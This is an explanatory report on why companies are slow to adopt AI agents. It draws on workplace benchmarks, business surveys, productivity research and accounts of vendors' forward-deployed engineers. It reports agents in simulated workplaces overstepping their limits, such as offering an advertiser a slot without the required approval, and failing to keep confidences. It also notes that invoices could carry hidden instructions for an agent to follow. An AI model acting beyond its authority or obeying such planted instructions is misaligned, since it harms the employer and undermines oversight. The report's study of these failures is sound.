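Most of the dispute is about the middle row, where calling the problem "information" or "ability" is partly a matter of taste. The company cares more about who can fix it. It can tell the agent each rule, or wait for a developer to build an agent that finds out the rules on its own.

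The test by Trinh and colleagues had nearly this design. Agents did far worse when they had to decide for themselves what to ask than when they had complete information. A simulated colleague would have answered their questions, so much of the shortfall belongs in the middle row. The tasks they failed even with complete information belong in the bottom row.

### Tests with all the materials supplied

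Most tests of AI at work can't show whether agents lack company knowledge, because they don't require any. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) explains this by separating two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains once a worker has the goal, the materials and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find those things or get them from other people. After a merger, for example, someone in human resources might have to work out the official start dates of a group of employees. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and several former employees. Some sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential.

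Barres and colleagues used a language model to read the papers behind 522 prominent AI benchmarks and record which of six organisational conditions each paper claimed to include: dependence on other people's tasks, scattered information, authority, timing, conflicting interests and changing circumstances. Only 118 benchmarks, or 23%, claimed any of them. Sixty-six dealt with scattered information, but only four involved knowledge held by colleagues, and only two involved tacit knowledge. All 27 that dealt with authority used the formal kind, such as a written policy. None tested whether an agent could work out who really makes a decision when it isn't the person on the organisation chart.

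A benchmark may contain conditions that its paper never mentions, so the true numbers could be higher. The number of benchmarks reported to include an organisational condition has also risen, from one of the 49 published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026.

Two of the best-known tests of professional work, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, include none of the six. In both, an agent works alone on a realistic job and gets the relevant materials at the start. If it fails, the most likely cause is that it can't do the work, because the job doesn't depend on an employer's unwritten rules.

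The two tests give different impressions of that ability. Simo called GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, a big breakthrough on GDPval, and Mercor's researchers cite the test as evidence that models now approach or beat professionals at technical tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, an Anthropic model that is no longer the company's latest scored only about 16%. With a score that low, agents would probably fail many freelance projects even if they were perfectly briefed. How much of the overhang is real therefore depends heavily on the kind of work.

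τ²-bench, a customer service test, comes closer to isolating an organisational condition. It compares an agent that does everything itself with one that has to guide a customer through some of the steps. Success falls substantially when the customer has to do some of the steps. Writing down every company rule would not remove this difficulty, because the agent would still have to get another person to do their part.

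### A day among simulated colleagues

The most informative test so far is *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026), which gives agents a day's work in simulated organisations. Each agent starts with a job title, an email address and a folder like one a new employee might get, with a handbook and notes on current work. It has to find its tasks in requests that are already in its inbox or arrive during the day by email, chat and calendar. The 100 tasks cover 60 occupations, and a language model plays 482 colleagues across them, each with their own role, authority and aims. The same model marks each run against a list of things the agent must or must not do.

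For every item on those lists, the researchers identified where in the simulated workplace the agent could have learned what was expected. A failure therefore can't be due to a rule that existed only in someone's head.

In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the listings and tell several colleagues. An advertiser's contract in the agent's files implies that the agent mustn't offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best performer in the study, did this task three times and got everything right once. In the other two runs, it offered the slot without approval. In one of those, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

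Across all 100 tasks, Astra 6.2 succeeded in 68.2% of single runs. Over three runs of each task, it solved 50.0% of tasks every time and 84.0% at least once. If all tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, those figures would have been about 32% (0.682³) and 97%, so some tasks were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. But on 34% of tasks it passed some runs and failed others, with the same files and rules available each time. Some of this variation may come from the simulated colleagues, who don't behave identically in every run. Even so, a company can't fix this kind of failure just by writing down more of what it knows.

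The study tested eleven models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort. On average, they met 92.8% of requirements whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of those whose difficulty was organisational. They met 61.3% of requirements that called for discretion or fairness. As in the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents tended to complete the task but overstep their limits in doing so.

The gap between 92.8% and 69.7% is partly a result of the study's design. Barres and colleagues deliberately chose technically easy work and made the organisational side hard, so the comparison doesn't show that organisational work is harder for agents in general. They also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary working day. The lead researcher works at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made training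 and test material and stands to gain if they decide their models need more of it.

The results on reasoning effort and general ability depend less on how hard the researchers made each kind of task. When models spent more effort on reasoning, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. A model's score on a broad index of capability correlated strongly with how well it met most requirements (0.87), but only weakly with whether it kept confidences (0.30). The second figure is imprecise because there were so few models. If it is roughly right, a company that waits for the next model may get a more capable agent that is no better at keeping confidences.

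The models often couldn't recognise these mistakes afterwards either, at least when nobody had told them what to look for. Barres and colleagues asked five of the models to mark completed runs without the lists of requirements, and four of them missed more than half of the failures. A company that has one agent check another may therefore still miss many mistakes.

Any simulated company also reflects the choices of the people who built it. *WorkWorlds* (2026) measured the effect of these choices using a pharmaceutical company reconstructed from a real firm's historical data. Experts selected files from the company to build a separate environment for each task, as benchmark designers usually do. For the same task, switching from one expert's environment to another's changed the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points on average. A difference of a few points between two workplace benchmarks may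 therefore come more from the choice of files than from the agents' ability.

*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests another part of Byrnes's comparison, the initiative an entrepreneurial newcomer shows in finding work. An always-running agent in a simulated company has to discover tasks as well as carry them out. In one example, three experiments finish at an AI laboratory that allows comparisons only between models trained on the same data, and software uses that rule to determine the correct outcome. Each request must state what the right answer depends on, such as who should receive a report, so that an agent that lacked instructions is less likely to be judged as lacking initiative.

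### The first day and the ninetieth

*CoworkerBench* also tested fifty-four professionals on the same simulated workdays. The average agent did better than they did on everything except discretion. The professionals were new to these imaginary organisations and their careers weren't at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. But if agents match capable people on their first day in an unfamiliar job, a general lack of ability doesn't explain well why companies are reluctant to use them.

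Real employees also come back after their first day and can learn from it. Patel objects that models don't improve in this way, though in his June essay he allowed that they might start out better than the average person at many tasks. Barres and colleagues ended their test after one day, so their results don't show whether the agent that offered the advertiser a slot would have learned from the sales manager's annoyance.

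Lambert and Patel would predict different results if the test continued for three months, with colleagues correcting the agent and saving every correction where the agent could find it. On Lambert's view, the agent should keep improving much as a new employee would, if it can retrieve the right correction at the right time. On Patel's, it should quickly stop repeating mistakes that a sentence can prevent, such as paying the contractor before the call, and then level off. The padded repair bills would be a good test of the two views. By the ninetieth day, the agent would have hundreds of the senior clerk's decisions on file, and it would either have begun to spot padded bills before she did or still be passing every bill whose hours and rates matched the contract.

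## What else slows companies down?

Even if the invoicing agent passes that test and, by the ninetieth day, spots padded repair bills as well as the senior clerk does, the company could gain very little from it. Suppliers would not be paid any sooner if every invoice waited four days for the warehouse to confirm a delivery, and the finance director might refuse to let software make payments at all. Many other companies never try an agent, and the reason they give most often is that they have no use for AI.

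### Companies that see no use for AI

In its winter supplement, the Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not, and let them choose several reasons. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers for North Carolina, where the results are close to the national ones. About 63% said AI didn't apply to their business. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, and the same share cited privacy or security. Only 7% cited cost, and 6% cited a shortage of skilled workers.

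British companies gave similar answers in *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Interviewers phoned 3,500 businesses in spring 2025 and asked what had kept them from adopting AI. DSIT emphasises that companies rated ethical concerns as the most significant barrier, but they rated only the barriers they had named, and few had named ethics. Multiplying the percentage of companies that named a barrier by the percentage of those that rated it significant gives a better idea of how many companies it held back.

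| Barrier | Companies that named it | Share of those that called it significant | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited AI skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |
| Missing or disorganised data | 21% | 70% | 15% |

A company that sees no use for AI may be right, or it may not have looked for one. One very small transport firm told DSIT's interviewers that someone would still have to go and collect the goods. Another respondent wanted AI to log statistics but hadn't worked out how. Differences between industries suggest that a lot of non-use is sensible. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 58% of British information and communication businesses used AI in June 2026, compared with 13% in construction.

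Still, builders also send invoices and answer emails, so AI must be relevant to some of their work. The ONS also found that AI use among businesses with at least ten employees has risen from about 12% to 35% since late 2023. Many of the new users presumably saw no use for AI a few years earlier.

Unfamiliarity with AI explains only part of the problem. The Bank of Canada (2026) surveyed 314 firms and found that 70% of the leaders who replied used AI themselves in a typical week. Yet more than half of the firms either used it infrequently or didn't use it and had no plans to. In the euro area, by contrast, firms that used AI little or not at all most often blamed a lack of skills, followed by worries about privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems (Cyprus Mail, *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026).

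This is at most weak evidence against the argument about unwritten knowledge, because DSIT's list of barriers didn't include it and a company that has never tried an agent can't have discovered what knowledge the agent lacks. The answers do more to explain why some companies don't use AI at all than why others use it so lightly. In the ONS survey, 41% of businesses said nothing had recently prevented or delayed their adoption of AI, but only 10% of those using it said they used it extensively.

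### The costs come first

Even a company with plenty of suitable work has to make other investments, such as retraining staff and redesigning processes, before it benefits from an agent. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that such investments at first make a major new technology look less productive than it is, and later make it look more productive than it is. This happens because accountants and statisticians record the wages a company spends on this work but seldom record what the work produces.

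For example, suppose a company has ten clerks who each process 1,000 invoices a year. In the first year of an AI project, two of them stop processing invoices to map the payment process, test the agent and train their colleagues. In the second year, all ten process invoices and, with the agent's help, complete 1,200 each.

| | Invoices processed | Invoices per clerk | Invoices per clerk, counting the preparation as output |
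|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First year | 8,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Second year | 12,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

If you count only invoices, productivity falls by 20% and then rises by 50%. But the two clerks spent the first year building something, and if that was worth what it cost, the company produced as much as before. In that case, productivity rose by 20% in the second year, and some of that is a return on the first year's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the dip and recovery a J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

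Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated the size of this hidden investment by comparing companies' stock-market value with the assets on their books. Investors will pay for well-trained staff and good processes even if accountants don't list them. In the journal version, after adjusting for such investments connected with computer hardware and software, they concluded that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. The estimate concerns computers, not agents, and it depends on investors having valued technology companies sensibly.

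A dip doesn't prove that a recovery will follow. The first row of losses in the example would look the same if the two clerks had wasted their year. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) gives the same warning and notes that an earlier study of AI investment found the gains concentrated among larger firms.

The best evidence on companies that adopted earlier kinds of AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census data for 2017 and 2021, when AI in a factory meant things like cameras that inspect products or software that forecasts sales. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33% less productive than similar factories. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict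 whether it used AI. If successful factories had adopted AI first, that would have hidden such a loss.

McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing factories whose managers did and didn't report a shortage of AI expertise. They estimated that AI lowered productivity by about 44%, but only in factories where the decision to adopt it was close. Even for those factories, the figure is hard to believe, because managers who reported no shortage used AI only about 8% more than the rest, and the method attributes the entire difference in productivity to that small difference in use. If the managers who reported no shortage were overconfident and ran their factories worse as a result, the calculation would count that harm as an effect of AI and magnify it many times.

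The smaller loss is easier to accept, and it seems to have been more than a matter of bookkeeping. Factories that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Older factories lost the most. About half of their loss was associated with giving up structured management practices, such as regular reviews of production targets. McElheran and colleagues describe one such practice at a car plant, where workers on the line noted problems on a whiteboard and managers passed the lessons on to others doing the same job. A factory that dropped such a practice when it installed AI would have lost a way of collecting unwritten knowledge.

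The early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. But this comparison leaves out the factories that closed, which may be the ones that AI hurt most.

Office agents don't require new robots, so their dip could be shallower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for approval. It didn't dip. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was higher still among those who had used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month, although by the paper's main estimate AI accounted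 for only a 46% increase. Conditions were unusually good, since the company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, to 44. If the extra spending caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45. That is low compared with an engineer's salary, but it excludes the time people spent checking the code, and nobody measured what the additional changes were worth.

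Buying an ordinary chatbot costs much less than adopting an agent. Half of the British companies that could tell DSIT what they spent on AI in 2024 had spent £2,000 or less. But about 77% of the companies using AI had seen no change in revenue, so a manager who has bought a cheap tool can still be unsure whether to pay for a more advanced one.

### Saving time on one step

Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that when a company changes one part of a system and the rest doesn't keep up, "things start to come unglued." In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, Sanjeev Vohra, technology chief of the business services company Genpact, gives the example of paying a supplier, in which the purchasing department places an order, someone else confirms that the goods have arrived, and the finance team checks the documents and pays.

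Suppose purchasing can handle 100 orders a day, the warehouse 60 deliveries and finance 80 invoices. If an agent lets finance process 300 invoices, the company will still pay only 60 a day, because the warehouse can't receive more deliveries than that. The finance clerks will have more spare time, but the company benefits only if it gives them other useful work or stops paying for those hours.

The software company in He and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring but a crude measure of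 quality. A company might not be able to relax its checks on invoice payments in this way.

AI helped much more with newer code. Developers' output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Old programs often depend on decisions that nobody recorded, which could explain the difference. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

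Genpact surveyed 2,005 executives in 17 industries. The most common obstacle to getting measurable value from AI, named by some 46%, was difficulty redeploying the time it saves, even though 77% said their companies had a defined approach to the problem. On average, executives said 49% of the AI projects they had funded over the past two years had delivered the expected value. Only 9% said their companies had completed a major change in how they operate.

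Genpact sells help with this kind of change and sponsored a Newsweek webinar that Mills's article advertises. The executives were also judging their own companies. About 79% said they had agents in production, but Genpact's head of research told Mills that some may have been counting chatbots. Genpact reports that the companies it ranks as "Leaders" are much more likely to pursue company-wide redesign and to trace AI spending to profit. That comparison is partly circular, because Genpact now ranks companies partly by the value they get from AI.

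Vohra's account of a life sciences company is more informative than the rankings. The company first gave AI tools to individual scientists. They benefited, but after a year the company wasn't getting products to market any faster. It then worked with the scientists to build a shared agent that used about 10,000 existing procedures to help them design experiments. Mills doesn't report whether products reached the market sooner after that. The second attempt also changed how the scientists worked and gave the AI far more of the company's knowledge, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

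*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that executives at several large companies said they had started with too many agents. Kyndryl, which runs other companies' computer systems, spent its first year counting agents before turning to whole processes. Salesforce went from hundreds of agents to a few it strongly believed would bring specific benefits.

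The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the start. It looked for frequent, laborious, data-heavy work, and its most successful choice was sales invoices, where the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months it used agents to process about $500 million of invoices for one product line, and its technology chief reports significant savings. The invoices are complicated, but they may not depend much on unwritten rules, since a formula and a laboratory result could settle most of the price.

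Fortune chose these companies because they ranked highly for their use of agents, so their experience can't show how often such projects fail. Adobe and Salesforce also sell products with agents built in. Still, the executives had reason to present their projects as successes, which makes their admissions of wasted effort more believable.

A Harvard initiative with Microsoft uses the term "last mile" for the difficulty of turning successful pilots into ordinary practice. After meeting leaders from a dozen large organisations, its researchers described seven "frictions" that hold companies back. One is "process debt", the inconsistent ways of working that a company accumulates over the years. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* gives the example of a professional services firm, operating in more than 170 countries, that had dozens of versions of the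 same process. The researchers suggest that companies ask whether they would have a process at all if they were starting today with agents.

They also conclude that model quality and data availability are rarely the main obstacle. One of the three authors is a marketing chief at Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and a dozen organisations are too few to show what is rare. But process debt is still a useful idea because it distinguishes documenting a process from improving it. If someone documented all the regional versions of a process, an agent could follow them, but the firm would then have automated dozens of processes when it needed one.

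### Permission to act

An agent can pay an invoice itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice about one does no harm until someone follows it. The agent needs access to the payment system, and someone has to decide how much it may pay and to whom. Companies often divide payment duties among several people to prevent fraud, so that a clerk who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. An agent that handled the whole job could do both. It would also read documents from outsiders, and a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice, hoping the agent would follow them.

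Companies also find it harder to assign responsibility when an agent makes a mistake. If a clerk pays the wrong account, her manager can ask why, retrain her or dismiss her. None of that works well with an agent. Software contracts also commonly limit what a vendor must pay when its product fails, so the customer may bear most of the loss. Auditors need to know who approved a payment and why, and even a complete log of the agent's actions may not show why.

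In DSIT's survey, companies were more likely to face significant barriers to using agents (32%) than to using AI that writes or processes text (18%). In *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, Daher, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 545 senior executives in 11 industries for HFS Research and Genpact. According to TechIntelPro, nearly 80% kept their agents under supervision, with a person approving most actions, and only 22% were comfortable giving them broad autonomy. The main barriers included regulatory risk and the difficulty of explaining what agents do.

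This level of supervision would limit savings even if agents made few mistakes. Some executives may supervise agents because they suspect nobody has told the agents about certain exceptions, in which case unwritten knowledge is part of the cause. But a regulator may require a person to approve a loan or a medical claim however well the agent knows the company.

Some critics think companies are too cautious. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued in The Economist that companies are restricting the technology before it can do its best work, and blamed IT departments' rules and cautious procedures. Microsoft agrees that many companies have too many pilots and too much bureaucracy. But Microsoft, which sells systems that establish who is asking, what they may see and what each agent did, says companies can't use agents widely without such systems.

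The disagreement is easier to settle one control at a time. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a year and a clerk who costs £30 an hour spends two minutes approving each one. The approvals take about 333 hours and cost about £10,000 a year. That is worthwhile if they prevent £50,000 of mistaken payments a year, but not if they prevent only £5,000. Few companies will know which is true until they have supervised the agent for a while, so heavy supervision may be sensible at first even if it later proves unnecessary. It is much harder to justify a committee taking six months to approve a trial in which an agent only reads old invoices.

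### Who loses if the agent works

Some company knowledge stays unwritten because the people who have it benefit from keeping it to themselves. The senior clerk who can spot a padded repair bill is valuable partly because nobody else can. If she teaches the agent to do it, her employer gains and she becomes easier to replace. The Harvard researchers want companies to stop treating expert judgement as a "protected credential" and to record it as something the company owns. *The gap between AI technical capability and organizational readiness in enterprise transformation*, a summary of their work by the AI vendor Viviscape, describes experts who hoard knowledge when AI threatens their professional identity.

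Managers can have similar reasons to hold back. A department head whose status depends on the size of her team may not want an agent that makes a third of it unnecessary. An agent can also create extra work for one department and savings for another. For example, the finance department might report savings from an agent that works only when purchasing staff fill in a longer order form.

Employees have some reason to worry about deeper uses of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that companies were more likely to report cutting jobs if they used AI in more business functions and invested more in changing their operations around it, though such cuts were rare. After accounting for these factors, it found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI in their own tasks. An employee may therefore be happy to use a chatbot for her emails but worry when her company redesigns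 her department around AI. This would help explain why adoption is broad but shallow.

There is little direct evidence that employees obstruct AI. Only 9% of the factory managers in McElheran and colleagues' study named employees' attitudes as a barrier, while 43% named cost and 28% named the difficulty of finding a use. British businesses surveyed by the ONS also cited employees' concerns less often than cost or lack of expertise. But these surveys may miss some obstruction, because employees who hold something back are unlikely to tell their managers, and managers are unlikely to list their own interests among the obstacles.

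Employers can respond by requiring workers to cooperate. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Such pressure may get people to use a tool, because the employer can see who has logged in. It is less likely to get them to share what they know, because the employer can't tell whether a senior clerk has explained everything or only enough to look cooperative.

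### What better documentation would change

Unwritten knowledge partly overlaps with these other explanations. Finding out how a company really works and recording it for an agent is one of the investments behind the J-curve, and the two clerks who left their invoices for a year would have spent much of that year on this work. A company that writes more down must therefore spend more at the start, before it knows whether the agent will succeed.

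Good records would help an agent most if it already had permission to act and a steady supply of suitable work. It could look up the contractor, the finance director's phone call, and who took over from the head of operations. Records would also help the security team set permissions, because the team can't program a spending limit that exists only as an understanding between two managers. A company that maps a process might find uses for AI that it had missed.

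But records wouldn't help the warehouse confirm deliveries faster, give the code reviewers more hours or settle who is liable for a mistake. They also wouldn't create office work at a firm that mostly moves goods, and collecting them would depend on people who might lose out as a result. Most companies that don't use AI at all probably need something else before documentation.

No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the gap in adoption, but a company can check its own case by giving an agent complete instructions for one process, such as paying suppliers, and timing the whole process. If the agent makes fewer mistakes but payments take as long as before, something other than missing instructions was delaying them.

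## What do vendors' implementation specialists do inside a customer's company?

AI vendors now offer to send forward-deployed engineers to help companies with work they could do themselves, such as writing instructions for paying suppliers. These engineers learn how the customer's staff do a job and build software around it. Vendors often describe this as learning things that aren't written down. In the cases on record, engineers have also spent a lot of time getting permission to use databases, and sometimes their most useful contribution was a better idea of how to build with AI.

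### From Palantir to the AI laboratories

The job began at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose early customers were intelligence and defence agencies. Rijo (2026) explains in *Forward-deployed engineer* that even a demonstration for such a customer could take weeks of confidentiality agreements and security clearances. Sending engineers to work inside the agencies helped Palantir solve this access problem as well as technical ones.

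Accounts of the name's origin differ. Rijo reports that Shyam Sankar, now Palantir's technology chief, claims to have coined it in 2007, when his chief executive wanted the company's engineering to copy whatever made French restaurants good. The venture capital firm a16z dates it to 2011, when Palantir gave the title to its solutions and integration engineers, roles that typically had low status in the industry. Palantir also called them "Deltas", like the army's Delta Force.

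A Delta at Palantir brought many capabilities to one customer, writing whatever solved the customer's problem quickly, even if the code was messy. The company's "Devs" each built one capability for many customers, and they rebuilt the useful parts of the Deltas' code so that they would work elsewhere. Much of Foundry, Palantir's commercial platform, began this way. Until 2016 the company had more Deltas than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025).

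*Reflections on Palantir*, an essay by an engineer who worked there for eight years from 2015, describes an early project at the aircraft maker Airbus. The engineer moved to Toulouse for a year and worked in the factory four days a week. Airbus's chief executive had said his biggest problem was building the A350 airliner faster, so the team wrote software that put work orders, missing parts and quality problems on one screen. Workers could also search for earlier defects and see how colleagues had fixed them.

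The essay credits the software with helping to quadruple the pace of production. Ted Mabrey, a Palantir executive, gave a much smaller figure, a 33% ramp-up in 2017, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*. The two figures may cover different periods. Neither isolates the software's effect, because Airbus was already trying hard to build more A350s. The engineer who wrote the essay also owns Palantir shares.

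OpenAI copied the approach in 2025 with a team of two. By August 2026 that team had about 140 people, and a separate OpenAI company doing the same kind of work had about 200, according to Ojstersek's *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* suggests the reason is commercial, because developers find it harder to win customers on model quality alone as the leading models become more alike.

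### Engineers, consultants and salespeople

Companies have long paid outsiders to advise them on technology or install it. These roles overlap, but they usually differ in who employs the specialist and what the customer has when the work ends.

| Role | Employer | What the customer has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | A consulting firm | Advice on what to change |
| Systems integrator | An IT services firm | Products from several vendors, connected and configured |
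| Sales engineer | The vendor | A demonstration or design that helps it decide whether to buy |
| Forward-deployed engineer | The vendor | New software running in its own systems |

OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers write code on the customer's own systems, which its solutions architects rarely do, according to Rijo. The engineers' work is also supposed to change what OpenAI sells. A platform team joins them on customer projects and turns what they build into reusable parts.

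In practice, Orosz found, every company defines the role in its own way. The finance software company Ramp wants its forward-deployed engineers to help close sales, while Lindy, which makes software for managing agents, expects them to act partly as technical consultants. Consultancies use the title too. Deloitte uses it in a job advert, *Palantir Forward Deployed Engineer*, and the services firm behind *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* admits that it calls its consultants forward-deployed engineers by default. The Stack, a technology news site, regards the role as a very successful rebrand of "professional services".

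That is too dismissive of Palantir, which turned years of custom work into a product, but it may be fair to a firm that has only changed its job titles. The best test of the difference is whether anything an engineer learns from one customer improves the product for the next.

### From diagnosis to handover

According to OpenAI (2026), a typical engagement by its Deployment Company starts by diagnosing where AI could help most. The Deployment Company's engineers and the customer then choose a few workflows, and the engineers build, test and install a system for them. Public accounts of real engagements give little detail, so this section illustrates the steps with the imaginary company that has the invoice backlog, and adds real cases where they exist.

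The engineers begin by finding out where the time goes. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) uses the example of a network of medical practices, where engineers would ask clinicians which tasks take up most of their time. In an accounts department, clerks might explain that invoices wait four days for the warehouse to confirm deliveries, and that someone spends every Monday phoning suppliers about missing order numbers. The engineers would record both facts, which the official process chart omits, in a map of the real process, with a time and a volume for each step. A vendor that sells AI has little reason to conclude that the company mainly needs another person in the warehouse, so the customer should ask for the map as well as the recommendation.

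Next, the engineers and the customer's managers choose what to work on. Colin Jarvis, who leads forward-deployed engineering at OpenAI, told Ojstersek that his team should look for problems where the solution is worth far more than the work it takes. The accounts department might start with matching invoices to orders and leave the repair bills for later.

Old disagreements tend to come out at this stage. For example, purchasing may want to pay small suppliers at once while finance wants to wait 60 days. The engineers can't program the agent until someone with the authority to decide does so, which makes the company adopt a rule it didn't have before. That rule then goes into the project's written scope, along with the measure of success.

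### Watching and asking

The engineers then sit with the people who do the work. In 2026, according to Forrester, Uber sent 30 of its own engineers, rather than a vendor's, to sit in finance, legal and human resources for two weeks at a time. Its technology chief explained that nobody can automate such work by looking at diagrams or documentation. Sixteen teams took part over two months. A financial report that used to take two days now takes ten minutes, and allocating capital among 150 cities takes 30 minutes instead of 15 hours.

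These are large improvements, though Forrester doesn't report how long people spend checking the results. Uber's engineers may also have had an easier time than outsiders would, because they already knew the company's systems.

Watching helps because, as von Hippel found in his study of faulty machines, nobody can tell which facts matter until someone works on the problem where it happens. An engineer beside the accounts clerk would see her call the finance director before paying the contractor, and could ask why. But the engineer would see this only if the contractor's invoice arrived during the visit.

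How much a visitor misses depends on how rare the exceptions are. If one arises at random, *r* times a year on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in a visit lasting *t* years is:

1 − e^(−*rt*)

The table compares Uber's two weeks with 45 days, the usual length of an engagement by Amazon's engineers.

| How often the exception arises | Chance of seeing it in two weeks | Chance of seeing it in 45 days |
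|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 37% | 77% |
| Once a quarter | 14% | 39% |
| Once a year | 4% | 12% |

Even on the longer visit, the engineers would miss most exceptions that arise once a quarter or less. To find those, they have to ask questions or read old records.

OpenAI's engineers ask customers' employees a lot of questions. Jarvis described a current project in Japan, where a customer is using AI to move old software to newer technology. Migrating a single system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer there might spend a day with the payments team, learning what has to go right for the migration to succeed. People can usually answer such questions once someone thinks to ask them, and the engineer can write the answers as rules. Watching and asking wouldn't fully capture the senior clerk's sense of when a repair bill is padded.

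OpenAI tells new engineers to expect to spend about half their time on site, although those in Japan and the United Arab Emirates spend around 80%. It also deliberately mixes engineers who know the customer's industry with others who don't. Jarvis thinks the outsiders are more likely to challenge usual practice. They may also ask questions that an insider would be embarrassed to ask, such as why anyone phones the finance director at all.

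### Getting the data

An agent also needs access to the customer's records and tools. The former Palantir engineer considers getting that access the core of Palantir's work. Engineers would spend a pilot of 8 to 12 weeks getting access to data, then scramble in the last week to have something to demonstrate. The formats were often awkward, but the harder problem was usually a team whose position in the customer's company depended on controlling the data. Sankar told Stratechery that Palantir had designed its first product for customers whose data was already joined up. All of them claimed that it was, but in practice it was "a complete mess".

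During this work, the engineers learn things that nobody has written down, such as who really controls each database, which of two conflicting systems the staff trust, and what the odd codes mean. A clerk might explain that status 7 in the payment system used to mean "cancelled" but has meant "ask the lawyers" since 2019. The engineers record these facts in access permissions, definitions and code.

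Amazon's engineers install a "semantic layer" in the customer's account. It connects to the company's data sources, uses AI to add descriptions of what they contain, and publishes a map of how everything relates, which agents can consult. Amazon promises that expertise will be stored in the customer's code and won't depend on people who might leave. That can be true only of expertise that was already in the data or that somebody adds. The habit of ringing the finance director isn't in any database, so the map would omit it unless an engineer heard about it and added it.

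Much of this step is ordinary software work, and better documentation would not have made it unnecessary.

### Tests, trials and corrections

After a day with the Japanese payments team, Jarvis's engineer might spend the next day turning what she heard into tests. A test gives the system a case and compares its response with the correct one. At the invoice company, the engineers could take several hundred old invoices, hide the outcomes from the agent, and check whether it made the same decisions as the clerks.

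Tests can preserve knowledge that nobody can fully explain. A senior clerk who can't give a rule for spotting padded repair bills can still go through 50 old bills and mark the ones she would question. Her marks record some of her judgement, and the engineers can check every new version of the agent against them.

But the engineers have to choose the cases carefully. If 20 invoices in every 100 are exceptions, a random sample of 50 would contain about ten exceptions, perhaps each of a different kind. Old records can also be misleading, because they include the clerks' mistakes and leave out the call to the finance director. For the contractor's invoice, the right answer is to stop and ask, and only someone who knew about the call could write that into the test.

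Next, the specialists run a trial with live work. The best-documented result from an AI developer's engineers is at the Spanish bank BBVA. Zhao, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the bank's staff had spent months building an AI tool to analyse credit risk. An engineer from OpenAI proposed a different design that included agents to review other agents' work. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

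A credit tool that is wrong one time in five still needs close supervision. The case is also little evidence that the bank's unwritten knowledge was the obstacle. A BBVA risk manager recalled the engineer telling the bank's staff how people build such systems, and that knowledge came from OpenAI. BBVA is a founding partner in OpenAI's Deployment Company, so it has an interest in portraying it favorably.

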